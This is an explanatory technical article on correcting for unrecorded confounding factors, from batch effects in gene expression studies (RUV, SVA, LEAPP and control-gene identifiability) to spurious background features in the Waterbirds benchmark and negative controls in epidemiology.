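# Removing a model's unwanted dependencies when the confounding factor was never labeled

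## When a model relies on something nobody recorded

Confounding happens when two influences on the data vary together, so that the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. Standard statistical methods can separate them if both were recorded, but the job is much harder if one was not. Geneticists may report differences between diseases that are really differences between laboratories, and an image classifier may score well by relying on the scenery, when the dataset doesn't record the laboratory or the scenery. Genomics and machine learning have each built methods for this situation, but they use different terms and define success differently.

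### Tumours and birds

The subtypes of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, differ in gene expression (how active each gene is). A study large enough to tell them apart usually combines data from several laboratories, whose equipment affects the measurements in different ways. Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015), in *Correcting gene expression data when neither the unwanted variation nor the factor...*, warn that if the subtypes are unevenly spread across laboratories, a gene's measured expression can seem to vary by subtype when it varies only by laboratory.

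A longer, earlier version under the same title, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2012), demonstrates this on 147 real tumours of three subtypes. Three laboratories had measured all the tumours, each using a different kind of chip. The experimenters tested whether k-means, an algorithm that sorts samples into a chosen number of clusters by similarity, would recover the subtypes. They used an error score that runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no match. When they included every tumour from every laboratory, the raw data scored 2 because the algorithm sorted by laboratory. They then kept only a different subtype from each laboratory, apart from a handful of samples. The raw data now scored 0 because the algorithm was still sorting by laboratory, and the laboratories now matched the subtypes.

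The subtype is the *target*, the quantity the analyst wants to study or predict (called the "factor of interest" in genomics papers). If nobody records the laboratory, it is a *hidden factor*, an unrecorded influence on the data that correlates with the target.

The other case is a set of images with a deliberate flaw. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The model must tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest. The background is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not where the model must work.

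This dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images in four *groups*, one for each combination of label and background. There are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), whose table appears to swap the two class names. The 240 images in the two small groups are *conflicting examples*, in which the spurious feature is associated with the wrong label. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the training images correctly.

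*Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimization, aims to minimize a model's average error on the training set. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a common image network, this way. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. It had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had largely memorized the exceptions.

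### When the factor is on record

A confounding factor is easy to deal with if it was recorded. Suppose a study has 100 tumours of subtype A and 100 of subtype B. Laboratory 1 processed 80 of the A tumours and 20 of the B tumours, and laboratory 2 processed the rest. A certain gene is equally active in both subtypes, but laboratory 1's equipment reads two units too high. The average for A is therefore 1.6 units too high and the average for B is 0.4 units too high, so the subtypes seem to differ by 1.2 units. Comparing A with B within each laboratory removes this difference.

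Linear regression makes that comparison automatically once the analyst adds a column for the laboratory. The usual model is

$$Y = X\beta + W\alpha + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ holds the measurements, one row per tumour and one column per gene; $X$ holds the target; $W$ holds the laboratory; and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The numbers in $\beta$ give each gene's response to the target. The numbers in $\alpha$ are *loadings*: the strength with which the laboratory affects each gene. With $X$ and $W$ both known, as Jacob and colleagues put it, the problem "essentially boils down to a linear regression".

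How well this works depends on how evenly the subtypes fall across laboratories. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences may lead to...*, work out the arithmetic. The regression takes the A–B difference inside each laboratory $i$ and averages these differences with weights

$$\nu_i = \frac{1}{1/n_{iA} + 1/n_{iB}}$$

where $n_{iA}$ and $n_{iB}$ count the tumours of each subtype there. In the invented study each laboratory has weight 16, for a total of 32. Had each laboratory processed 50 tumours of each subtype, the total would be 50. The lopsided allocation therefore wastes about a third of the information, even though everyone knows which laboratory did what. And a laboratory that saw only one subtype has weight zero. If that is true of every laboratory, there is nothing left to average.

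Knowing the confounding factor doesn't help when it coincides completely with the target. In the glioblastoma experiment, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed used a simple correction that subtracts each laboratory's average from its own measurements. When the data included all tumours from all laboratories, they found that this cut the clustering error from 2 to 0.3. When each laboratory contributed only one subtype, it raised the error from 0 to 1.93, because each laboratory's average was also a subtype's average, and subtracting it removed the differences between subtypes along with those between laboratories.

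For images, the counterpart of the extra column is *group-balanced training*, which makes all four groups count equally. Subsampling does this by discarding images until every group is the size of the smallest, while reweighting draws images from the small groups more often. Either way, a water background becomes equally common for both labels, so it no longer predicts the label.

Idrissi and colleagues use an artificial problem to illustrate why a network might rely on the background. One input always indicates the right class, while a spurious input only correlates with it. The spurious input has a larger scale, so the model learns it faster. Under standard training, the model uses the spurious input for most of the data, then memorizes the exceptions through 1,200 columns of random noise. Subsampling removes the correlation between the spurious input and the class, and the model then uses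 the reliable input instead.

Two teams measured how much balancing helps on Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) trains the model to reduce error on whichever group currently has the highest error.

| | Standard training | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 88.0 | – | 91.4 |
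| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |

Subsampling leaves 56 images per group, 224 in all, and still gives the best result in its row. But the two teams' baselines in the first column differ by almost 22 points, even though both used the same dataset, type of network and kind of training. Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely, trying 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size for each method. Balancing improves the result by either 24 points or about three, depending on which baseline one trusts.

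### What goes missing with the label

Without the laboratory column, the analyst has to estimate $W$ from the gene measurements themselves, usually by *factor analysis*. This method looks for a few hidden columns, each with one number per tumour, such that every gene's measurements are roughly a weighted sum of those columns plus noise specific to that gene. If thousands of genes all read high in the same forty tumours, one hidden column can account for that, but a tumour subtype can produce this pattern as well as a laboratory can. Gerard and Stephens (2017), in *Unifying and Generalizing Methods for Removing Unwanted Variation Based on Negative Controls*, note that in gene expression studies the dominant shared patterns typically contain the signal of interest, so removing them risks removing the signal.

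More data will not settle the matter. With one target and one hidden factor, for any number $c$,

$$X\beta + W\alpha = X(\beta - c\,\alpha) + (W + c\,X)\,\alpha$$

Both sides produce the same measurements. On the left, a gene responds to the subtype with strength $\beta$. On the right, it responds with strength $\beta - c\,\alpha$, and the hidden column shifts to make up the difference. A quantity is *identifiable* if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. Here $\beta$ is not identifiable without some restriction on $W$.

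A little outside knowledge can break the tie. A *negative control* is a measurement or sample known in advance not to respond to the target, though the hidden factor may still affect it. Geneticists often use housekeeping genes, which run basic functions of the cell and should be about equally active in every subtype. For such a gene, $\beta$ is zero. The right-hand side of the equation would give it a response of $-c\,\alpha$. If the laboratory affects the gene at all, this response is zero only when $c$ is zero. The RUV ("removal of unwanted variation") family of methods builds on this idea.

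A *replicate* is a repeated measurement of the same thing, so any difference between replicates is unwanted. If two laboratories measure the same tumour, subtracting one profile from the other cancels the effect of the tumour's subtype and leaves laboratory effects and noise. Jacob and colleagues point out that replicates reveal only factors that differ between them. Replicates therefore often reveal technical factors but rarely biological ones.

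Randomization does not fully protect against a hidden factor. Gerard and Stephens took 20 samples from a gene expression dataset, split them at random into two groups of ten and tested every gene for a difference between the groups. Because the split was random, the p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in each of three random splits they clearly were not. All the genes share the same split, so if it happens to line up with a hidden factor, it distorts the results for every gene that factor affects.

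Without background labels for Waterbirds, nobody can form the groups, so nobody can balance them or compute worst-group accuracy. An *overseer*, meaning a person or team responsible for checking and correcting what a model relies on, sees an average accuracy of 97.3% and has no reason to look further. Idrissi and colleagues also used the labels to choose among training settings, for standard training as well as for the balanced methods. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

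Some methods try to use a coarser kind of label, which records only the environment each example came from. An *environment* is a part of the data within which the link between the spurious feature and the class label is stable, though the link differs between environments. If one nature reserve supplied photographs with 95% of waterbirds on water and another supplied photographs with 60%, each reserve would be an environment. A reliable feature, such as webbed feet, should predict the class equally well in both, whereas water would not. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, observe that environment labels are often missing too, because they are hard to obtain or privacy rules forbid collecting them. Even where hospital or device codes are plentiful, it may be unclear which of them define useful environments. Their method is one of a family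 that guesses the environments from a trained model's behaviour.

A recorded label is also not always the right one to use. Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed give the example of a scanner whose temperature affects its readings. Including temperature in the regression corrects for a straight-line effect, but the true effect may be curved or depend on something else. They suggest that it can be better to treat a known factor as unknown and estimate it.

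### Three goals under one name

People who want to "remove" a hidden factor may have different goals, and a method can achieve one while failing at another.

One goal is to estimate a single effect without bias, such as how much a gene responds to a subtype, and to measure how uncertain that estimate is. Much of genomics research has this goal. The data don't need to be cleaned, provided the model accounts for their messiness.

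Another goal is to produce a cleaned dataset or internal representation that other people can use without having to think about laboratories again. Genomics researchers also do this, especially when they want to discover clusters and have no target for a regression. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation...*, call this two-step correction, whereas one-step correction keeps the batch (a set of samples processed together) in the final model.

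Cleaning the data before testing can give badly wrong results. Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. After cleaning the data with the program ComBat, set to preserve the differences between treatments, they found 2,011 genes that differed. When they instead included batch in the statistical model, they found 11. The cleaned data carry errors from the estimated batch effects, and the later test doesn't account for those errors. In the invented study above, the test would be calculated as though the total weight were 50 when it is 32.

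Cleaning a representation also requires assumptions. In *Revisiting batch effect correction*, Harrar and Shaham (2026) seek a representation that is statistically independent of the batch, and they assume that the biology is already independent of it. They call the problem as the field has posed it "ill-defined" and consider the conditions for identifiability an open question. The independence assumption is reasonable when every laboratory receives a similar mix of samples. It is false for the tumours with one subtype per laboratory, where a representation independent of the laboratory could contain no information about the subtype.

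Machine learning researchers mostly pursue a third goal, a predictor that keeps working when the correlation changes. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) states it formally. At test time, every combination of label $y$ and spurious feature $z$ is equally common, provided each value appeared in training, even if the two never appeared together. The distribution of images $x$ within each combination, $p(x \mid y, z)$, stays the same. For the birds, that means equal numbers in all four groups and no change in what the pictures within a group look like. A network can meet this goal and still represent the background in full, as long as its answer does not depend on the background. Some researchers do remove spurious features from the representation as a means to this goal. Creager and colleagues, for example, seek features whose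 relation to the label is the same in every environment. But good accuracy on the four groups of birds does not establish that the representation no longer contains the background.

### Kinds of evidence

Proofs can show which assumptions are enough to reach these goals without the label and where no method could succeed, but not whether real data meet those assumptions. Gene studies with known answers, such as the sex of a patient, can show whether a correction recovers something true from real measurements. Benchmarks like Waterbirds can rank methods on a dependency that somebody chose in advance and labeled for scoring. Audits of those benchmarks can show how much of a method's success came from using labels to choose its settings. Laboratory imaging, where experimenters can include control samples in every batch, can test whether the genomic approach also works on a neural network's features.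 Studies of language models can show what happens when there are too many candidate spurious features to list and the human judgments used as labels may share the same dependency.

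## Proofs that control genes can reveal hidden factors

An analyst who knows enough about a few genes in advance can tell a target apart from a hidden factor. Most of the genomics methods share a linear model, which determines how many genes this takes and what they have to be like. In *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2015) proved that the model has only one answer under either of two conditions, and showed that several existing algorithms amount to the same two-step calculation.

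### The shared model

The model has two equations:

$$Y = X\beta^{T} + Z\Gamma^{T} + E, \qquad Z = X\alpha^{T} + W$$

$Y$, $X$ and $\beta$ mean the same as in the earlier regression, with $p$ genes, $n$ samples and the target scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The $r$ hidden factors are now $Z$, with loadings $\Gamma$. The numbers in $\alpha$ measure how strongly each hidden factor correlates with the target. $W$ is the part of the hidden factors unrelated to the target, with variance 1, and $E$ is noise that is independent across genes.

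Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$Y = X(\beta + \Gamma\alpha)^{T} + W\Gamma^{T} + E$$

An analyst who ignores the hidden factors and regresses each gene on the target therefore estimates the *observed effect*

$$\tau = \beta + \Gamma\alpha$$

which is the true effect plus a bias. The bias is larger for genes with larger loadings, and it vanishes if $\alpha$ is zero.

The loadings $\Gamma$ are the easier part to recover. Tumours of the same subtype have the same value of $X$, so the differences between them must come from $W\Gamma^{T} + E$. Factor analysis of those differences recovers $\Gamma$, provided each factor affects enough genes. Formally, after any one gene is deleted, the remaining genes must still contain two separate sets whose loadings each distinguish all $r$ factors. This requires at least $2r + 1$ genes, a condition easily met in a study of thousands. Factor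 analysis recovers $\Gamma$ only up to a rotation of the factors, so it cannot determine which factor is which, but this does not affect $\beta$.

Even when $\tau$ and $\Gamma$ are known exactly, $\beta$ cannot be determined. The ambiguity shown earlier for one hidden factor remains with $r$ of them, because there are $p$ equations, one per gene, and $p + r$ unknowns.

### Two conditions that fix the answer

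The *control condition* is that the analyst knows a set $C$ of genes whose true effects are all zero, and that the loadings of those genes, $\Gamma_C$, have rank $r$. Rank $r$ means that each hidden factor leaves a pattern on the controls that no combination of the other factors could produce, which requires at least $r$ controls.

The proof starts with the controls, where $\beta$ is zero, so $\tau_C = \Gamma_C\alpha$. If two values of $\alpha$ satisfied this equation, $\Gamma_C$ would map their difference to zero. But $\Gamma_C$ has rank $r$, so it maps only the zero vector to zero, and the two values must be equal. This determines $\alpha$, and $\beta = \tau - \Gamma\alpha$ then gives $\beta$ for every other gene.

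The rank requirement means that a control is useless if the hidden factor doesn't affect it. This is easy to overlook, because people tend to think of a good control as one that nothing affects. Gerard and Stephens give two kinds of control gene that differ in which factors they can reveal. Laboratories add spike-in controls to the sample, so these can reveal technical factors such as the batch. Housekeeping genes belong to the patient and can also reveal biological factors such as ancestry. If the hidden factor is ancestry, spike-ins have zero loadings on it, and adding more of them doesn't help.

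The *sparsity condition* requires that most genes do not respond to the target, but it does not need a list of control genes. If every set of $s$ genes has loadings of rank $r$, the condition allows at most $(p - s)/2$ genes to respond.

To prove that this is enough, suppose two candidate answers produce the same observed effects. Each has at most $(p - s)/2$ responding genes, so together they have at most $p - s$. That leaves at least $s$ genes that respond in neither candidate. For those genes, the observed effect is $\Gamma\alpha$ under both candidates. Since their loadings have rank $r$, both candidates must have the same $\alpha$, and therefore the same $\beta$.

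With one hidden factor, the argument works like a majority vote. Suppose seven genes all have a loading of 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.6. Four of them do not respond to the target, so each shows an observed effect of 0.6. Even if the other three all show 0.9, an analyst can rule out $\alpha = 0.9$, because it would mean that the first four genes each respond by −0.3, and the condition allows only three genes to respond.

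The limit on how many genes can respond is loosest, at fewer than half, when a single hidden factor affects every gene. If the factor affects only a tenth of them, a set of genes has to include more than nine tenths of the total before it is certain to contain one with a nonzero loading. This raises $s$ and lowers the limit to fewer than 5% of genes. A hidden factor that affects few genes is therefore harder to handle by majority vote than one that affects them all.

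### What the missing label costs

Statisticians measure such methods against an *oracle*, an imaginary analyst who can see $Z$. The oracle regresses each gene on $X$ and $Z$ together, and the variance of the estimated effect for gene $j$ is

$$\left(1 + |\alpha|^2\right)\frac{\sigma_j^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the gene's noise variance and $|\alpha|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\alpha$. Without hidden factors the variance would be $\sigma_j^2/n$. So $1 + |\alpha|^2$ is the price of confounding for somebody who has the labels. With one hidden factor and $\alpha = 3$ it is 10, meaning that the study needs ten times as many samples for the same precision. The correlation between target and hidden factor is then $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95.

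The invented study of 200 tumours fits the formula. Its correlation of 0.6 between subtype and laboratory gives $\alpha = 0.75$ and a variance inflation factor of 1.5625, which equals the ratio of the two total weights, 50 and 32. As the allocation approaches one subtype per laboratory, $\alpha$ grows without limit.

Wang and colleagues proved that an analyst who cannot see $Z$ can do as well as the oracle in the limit of many samples and many genes. The hidden factors must be strong, meaning they affect a sizable share of genes however many the study measures. Under the control condition, the number of controls must also grow without limit. Under the sparsity condition, the sum of the true effects' absolute values, times $\sqrt{n}/p$, must shrink to zero.

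The formula suggests why the missing label doesn't make the estimate less precise. The observed effect of a gene has error variance $\sigma_j^2/n$, and so does each of its estimated loadings. Subtracting $\Gamma\alpha$ multiplies the errors in the loadings by $\alpha$, which adds $|\alpha|^2\sigma_j^2/n$. These two terms sum to the oracle's variance. The only other error comes from estimating $\alpha$, which can be done very precisely with a large number of genes.

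With few controls this last error does matter. The variance becomes $(1 + |\alpha|^2)(\sigma_j^2 + \Delta_j)/n$, where

$$\Delta_j = \Gamma_j\left(\Gamma_C^{T}\Sigma_C^{-1}\Gamma_C\right)^{-1}\Gamma_j^{T}$$

and $\Sigma_C$ holds the noise variances of the controls. Suppose there are two controls with loadings 1 and 2, and every gene has noise variance 1. For a gene with loading 1.5, $\Delta$ is $1.5^2/(1^2 + 2^2) = 0.45$, so the variance is 45% higher than the oracle's.

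Wang and colleagues checked the theory on simulated studies of 5,000 genes, of which about 5% responded to the target. They used 100 or 500 samples and 2 or 10 hidden factors, which together explained half the variance of the target. The control-based methods received 30 genuine controls, about the number of spike-ins in many microarray experiments. Plain regression, SVA (surrogate variable analysis) and RUV-4, a control-based method whose usual variance formula omits $\Delta$, all gave far too many false positives. Including $\Delta$ brought false positives down to the intended rate, with some loss of power. LEAPP, which relies on sparsity, also kept false positives under control. Since the data came from the model itself, these results test the formulas, not whether the assumptions hold for real genes.

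In the simulations, analysts also knew how many hidden factors there were, but in practice they have to guess. On a real dataset of 143 patients with chronic lung disease, one established procedure gave 33 factors and another gave 2. According to Wang and colleagues, guessing too high usually does little harm because the extra factors are weak and barely change the estimates.

### From principal components to LEAPP

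The algorithms differ mainly in which part of the data they use to find the hidden factors.

The simplest method is principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for the most variation across all genes. The analyst adds the top few patterns to the regression as though they were recorded factors. Population geneticists use a version called EIGENSTRAT to correct for ancestry. The method uses neither the control condition nor the sparsity condition. It works when the hidden factors dominate the data and the target contributes too little to show up among the top patterns. In simulations from *Multiple hypothesis testing adjusted for latent variables* (Sun, Zhang and Owen, 2012), it did well when the target's effects were weak but not when they were strong.

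SVA, by Leek and Storey, tries to avoid this by removing the target first. The analyst regresses every gene on $X$ and decomposes the residuals into a few shared patterns. But these patterns cannot correct the bias on their own. They are built from residuals that are uncorrelated with $X$, so adding them to the regression leaves the coefficient of $X$ unchanged. The harmful part of the hidden factor is $X\alpha$, which the first regression removed along with the target.

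SVA therefore goes back to the original measurements. An early version selects the genes with the weakest observed association with the target and uses their principal components, called surrogate variables, as estimates of the hidden factors. A later version weights every gene by how likely it is to be unaffected by the target, recomputes the components with those weights, and repeats both steps.

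Both versions assume sparse effects, but they use data that are still confounded to judge which genes are unaffected. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6. A gene with loading 1 and a true effect of −0.6 has an observed effect of zero, so it looks unaffected. An unaffected gene with loading 2 has an observed effect of 1.2, so the early version leaves it out, although it carries more information about the hidden factor. Wang and colleagues add that the reweighting is not guaranteed to converge. *An Efficient Approach to Screening Epigenome-Wide Data* lists a "supervised" option in the SVA software that lets an analyst who has controls supply them. This option in effect replaces the sparsity condition with the control condition.

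SVA also can't distinguish unwanted variation from biological variation that the analyst hasn't listed as a factor to protect. Varma, Puebla and Helms (2020), in *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect*, warn that unlisted differences such as sex and genotype will disappear, though they can be clinically important. This does little harm when estimating one effect, but it matters more when producing cleaned data, as in the *Systematic review of genome-wide gene expression studies of bipolar disorder*, which regressed each gene on the surrogate variables and used only the residuals in later analyses.

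RUV-2, the earliest of the RUV methods discussed here, starts with the control genes, whose model has no target term and reduces to $Y_C = Z\Gamma_C^{T} + E_C$. Any pattern these genes share must therefore come from the hidden factors, even if it correlates with the target. The analyst estimates $Z$ by running a factor analysis on the control genes, then regresses the other genes on both $X$ and the estimated $Z$.

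RUV-4 uses the controls later and for less:

1. Regress every gene on the target to get the observed effects $\tau$.
2. Run a factor analysis on the residuals of all genes to get the loadings $\Gamma$.
3. Regress the controls' observed effects on their loadings to get $\alpha$.
4. Subtract $\Gamma\alpha$ from $\tau$ to get $\beta$.

Suppose two controls have loadings of 1 and 2 and observed effects of 0.6 and 1.2. Neither responds to the target, so both effects must be bias, and $\alpha = 0.6$ fits them exactly. Another gene has a loading of 1.5 and an observed effect of 1.4. Its bias is $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so its true effect is 0.5.

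Sun and colleagues' method, LEAPP, replaces the controls in step 3 with the sparsity condition. It first rotates the data into new coordinates. The rotation gathers everything related to the target into a single set of $p$ numbers, one per gene, and leaves $n - 1$ sets free of the target. The analyst then uses the target-free sets to estimate the loadings and each gene's noise variance, alternating between the two. In the model, the noise is independent across sets, so errors in the estimated loadings are unrelated to errors in the observed effects.

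The analyst then regresses the observed effects of all the genes on their loadings. If there is one hidden factor, genes that don't respond to the target should lie on a line through the origin with slope $\alpha$, and responding genes are outliers. The fitting procedure first subtracts the current estimates of the true effects and fits the line. It then re-estimates the effects from the distances to the line, setting small ones to zero and keeping large ones unchanged, and repeats both steps. Shrinking the large ones too, as is more usual, would let outliers pull the line towards them. Finally, Sun and colleagues rank the genes by their distance from the line relative to the noise.

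| Method | Where the analyst finds the hidden factors | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | All genes, with the target still in the data | Hidden factors dominate the data |
| SVA | Genes that appear not to respond to the target | Sparse effects, and appearances that do not mislead |
| RUV-2 | Control genes | Control condition |
| RUV-4 | Residuals of all genes, then observed effects of the controls | Control condition |
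| LEAPP | Residuals of all genes, then observed effects of all genes | Sparsity condition |

### The RUV family as a missing-data problem

RUV-2 and RUV-4 look like different ideas, and it isn't obvious which one to prefer. Gerard and Stephens found a common description. They rotate the data as in LEAPP and then divide them into four blocks. With noise left out, the blocks contain the following:

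| | Control genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Part related to the target | Hidden factors | Hidden factors and true effects |
| Part free of the target | Hidden factors | Hidden factors |

True effects appear in only one block. The analyst could recover them by working out what values that block would have contained without them and subtracting those values. This is a *matrix imputation* problem, which means filling in the missing part of a table from the parts that are present.

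RUV-2 applies factor analysis to the left-hand column, then uses regression to extend the result to the other genes. RUV-4 applies factor analysis to the bottom row, then uses regression to extend the result upwards. Gerard and Stephens define RUV-3, which applies factor analysis only to the bottom-left block and then extends the result in both directions. They prove that a procedure belongs to both the RUV-2 and RUV-4 families exactly when it is a version of RUV-3.

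Treating the task as imputation removes the need to use factor analysis and linear regression. The general framework, RUV\*, accepts any method of filling in the missing block, including ones in which the hidden factors combine nonlinearly. RUVB, a Bayesian version, also carries forward the uncertainty of the filled-in values, which the earlier methods treat as exact. But every version needs the top-left block to be free of true effects, so the extra flexibility doesn't relax the assumption about the controls.

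### When the controls respond to the target

If the two earlier controls, with loadings 1 and 2, actually respond to the target by 0.2 and 0.4, their observed effects become 0.8 and 1.6. An analyst who still believes these effects are pure bias can fit them exactly with $\alpha = 0.8$. The gene with loading 1.5 and observed effect 1.4 then gets a correction of 1.2 instead of 0.9, and its estimated effect falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The fit is as good as it was with valid controls, so it does not reveal the error.

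In general, if the controls respond by $\Gamma_C\delta$ for some $\delta$, the estimate of $\alpha$ is too high by $\delta$ and every gene's estimate is off by $-\Gamma\delta$. This includes genes that don't respond at all. If $\delta = 0.2$, for example, such a gene with a loading of 1.5 would appear to respond by −0.3. This is the same freedom that made $\beta$ unidentifiable, so adding more controls that respond in the same proportion to their loadings makes the analyst more certain of the estimate without correcting the error.

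If the controls respond in some other proportion, the fit is no longer exact. For example, if both respond by 0.2, their observed effects are 0.8 and 1.4. No single $\alpha$ fits both, and least squares gives 0.72, with errors of 0.08 and −0.04. In a small study, these errors could easily pass for noise. With only one control, some $\alpha$ fits any response perfectly.

The proportional case arises only if the target affects the controls in much the same way as the hidden factor does. For example, if the hidden factor is how badly the samples decayed before processing, a disease that damages tissue might have a similar effect, since both could degrade the same fragile molecules. Even an analyst with no particular reason to suspect such a shared effect cannot rule it out from the controls alone.

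The test for confounding that Wang and colleagues derived has the same weakness. It multiplies the sum of squares of the estimated $\alpha$ by $n$ and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with $r$ degrees of freedom. In a study of 100 samples with one hidden factor that is unrelated to the target, and many controls that each respond to the target by 0.2 times their loading on that factor, the estimate of $\alpha$ would be around 0.2. The statistic would be around 4, just above the usual 5% cutoff of 3.84. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the hidden factor was confounding the study and would correct for it, which would introduce bias.

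Using both conditions is a partial safeguard. If most genes are unaffected, LEAPP should find a slope of 0.6 in the worked example even when the controls give 0.8. This disagreement shows that at least one assumption has failed, but not which one, because either bad controls or a target that affects most of the genome would explain it.

### Control outcomes in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have used negative controls since the 1950s, mostly to detect confounding and only recently to correct it. Their problem is harder than the geneticists' because they may have one or two controls instead of thousands of genes. *A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2018) distinguishes two kinds. A *negative control outcome*, like a control gene, is associated with the hidden factor but not affected by the exposure (the epidemiologist's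 name for the target). A *negative control exposure* is associated with the hidden factor or the exposure but does not affect the outcome.

Two of their examples show how control outcomes work as a check. After a 1981 earthquake in Athens, deaths from heart disease rose within days. Stress can't cause cancer deaths that quickly, so cancer deaths served as the control outcome. They did not rise, which supported the view that stress caused the heart deaths. In rural southern India, children whose water contained more *E. coli* had slightly more diarrhoea, but they also had more coughs and congestion, which contaminated water is unlikely to cause. Something else about their circumstances probably explained at least part of the association.

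Correcting the estimate takes more than one control outcome. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen construct a linear model with an exposure, an outcome, one control outcome and one hidden factor, then give two sets of parameters that fit the same data exactly. In one, the exposure raises the outcome by 1 per unit. In the other, it lowers the outcome by 1. In both, a regression on the exposure gives a slope of 1.5 for the outcome and 0.5 for the control. The true effect is

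$$\beta = 1.5 - k \times 0.5$$

where $k$ is the outcome's loading divided by the control's. The data are consistent with $k = 1$, which gives an effect of 1, and with $k = 5$, which gives −1. So even the sign is unidentifiable.

This is consistent with the control condition, which allows a single control when there is a single hidden factor. Factor analysis needs at least three measured variables to recover the loadings of one factor, and the epidemiologist in this example has two. But a genomics study gets $k$ from the thousands of other genes it measures.

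A negative control exposure is another way to get $k$. Among people with the same exposure, it can be associated with the outcome and the control outcome only through the hidden factor, so the ratio of those two associations is $k$. In studies of smoking during pregnancy, the father's smoking can serve as the control exposure, since it should have little direct effect on the fetus. Babies of smoking mothers were 150 grams lighter, and their body mass index at age seven was 0.15 higher. The father's smoking was associated with a birthweight 10 grams lower and a body mass index 0.11 higher. This makes $k$ −10/0.11, or about −91 grams per unit of body mass index, and the corrected effect of the mother's smoking is $-150 + 91 \times 0.15$, or about −136 grams.

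That answer assumes that smoking in pregnancy doesn't affect the child's later body mass index, which is doubtful. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen use the example to show what an analyst can do when the exposure affects the control. If smoking changes later body mass index by $m$, the corrected effect on birthweight is $-136 - 91m$ grams. For this effect to be zero, smoking would have to lower the child's body mass index by 1.5. Researchers suspect that smoking raises it, so the conclusion that smoking reduces birthweight still holds.

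An analyst can treat the contaminated control genes the same way. If they accept that the controls might respond by anything from 0 to 0.3 times their loadings, they can report that the true effect of the gene in the example lies between 0.2 and 0.65, which includes the correct value of 0.5. The data can't show how strongly the controls respond, so the range depends on an outside judgment about that.

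Time series sometimes provide both kinds of control without further data collection. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen examined air pollution and deaths in Philadelphia over 2,621 days, using the next day's pollution as the control exposure and the previous day's deaths as the control outcome. Pollution can't affect the previous day's deaths, yet the two were associated after adjustment for weather and season, which pointed to a hidden factor. The standard estimate of pollution's immediate effect (on the square root of the number of deaths) was 0.0084. With the two controls it fell to 0.0045, and the 95% interval, from −0.0006 to 0.0097, included zero.

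### Dropping the linear model

The factor $k$ is the simplest case of what Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen call a *confounding bridge*, a function of the control outcome and the exposure that has the same average as the real outcome at every value of the hidden factor. The bridge does not need to be linear, and the analyst can identify it using a suitable control exposure. Averaging the bridge over the control outcome then gives the average outcome at any level of exposure.

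The rank requirement becomes a condition called *completeness*. *Kernel Methods for Unobserved Confounding* (Singh, 2020) uses a form that requires the observed variables to vary richly enough that no two different functions of the hidden factor have the same average at every combination of the observed values. Singh uses this condition to build flexible estimators, for example to trace how birthweight changes with the number of cigarettes smoked when nobody recorded household income. He also proves that no bridge exists if the control exposure affects predictions of the outcome but is unrelated to the hidden factor once the analyst accounts for the recorded variables. Controls are valid only for the hidden factor the analyst has conjectured, and Singh calls the strategy "inappropriate" where domain knowledge can't support the assumptions.

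*Assumption-Lean Post-Integrated Inference with Surrogate Control Outcomes* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) proves that linearity is also unnecessary in the geneticist's situation, where there are many control outcomes and no control exposure. The controls must be independent of the target and the other outcomes once the hidden factor is fixed. Their joint distribution must also determine the hidden factor up to a relabeling of its values, and a completeness condition must hold. The proof recovers the hidden factor's distribution from the controls, then works out how the target depends on that factor, and finally how the other outcomes depend on both the factor and the target.

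Du and colleagues describe this result as impractical to use directly, so they also propose a procedure that asks for less. The analyst summarizes the controls in a few numbers per sample, $\hat{U}$, for instance by principal components. A flexible method such as a random forest then predicts the target from $\hat{U}$ and each gene from $\hat{U}$, and the analyst regresses the gene's prediction errors on the target's. For a single target, the quantity this aims at is

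$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y_j \mid U)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid U)]}$$

where $U$ is the true hidden factor. It is an average of the association between gene and target at each value of $U$, with more weight where the target varies more. If $U$ is the laboratory and $X$ the subtype, this reproduces the weights $\nu_i$ from the invented tumour study. It has a clear meaning whether or not the linear model is true, which is why the authors call the approach "assumption-lean".

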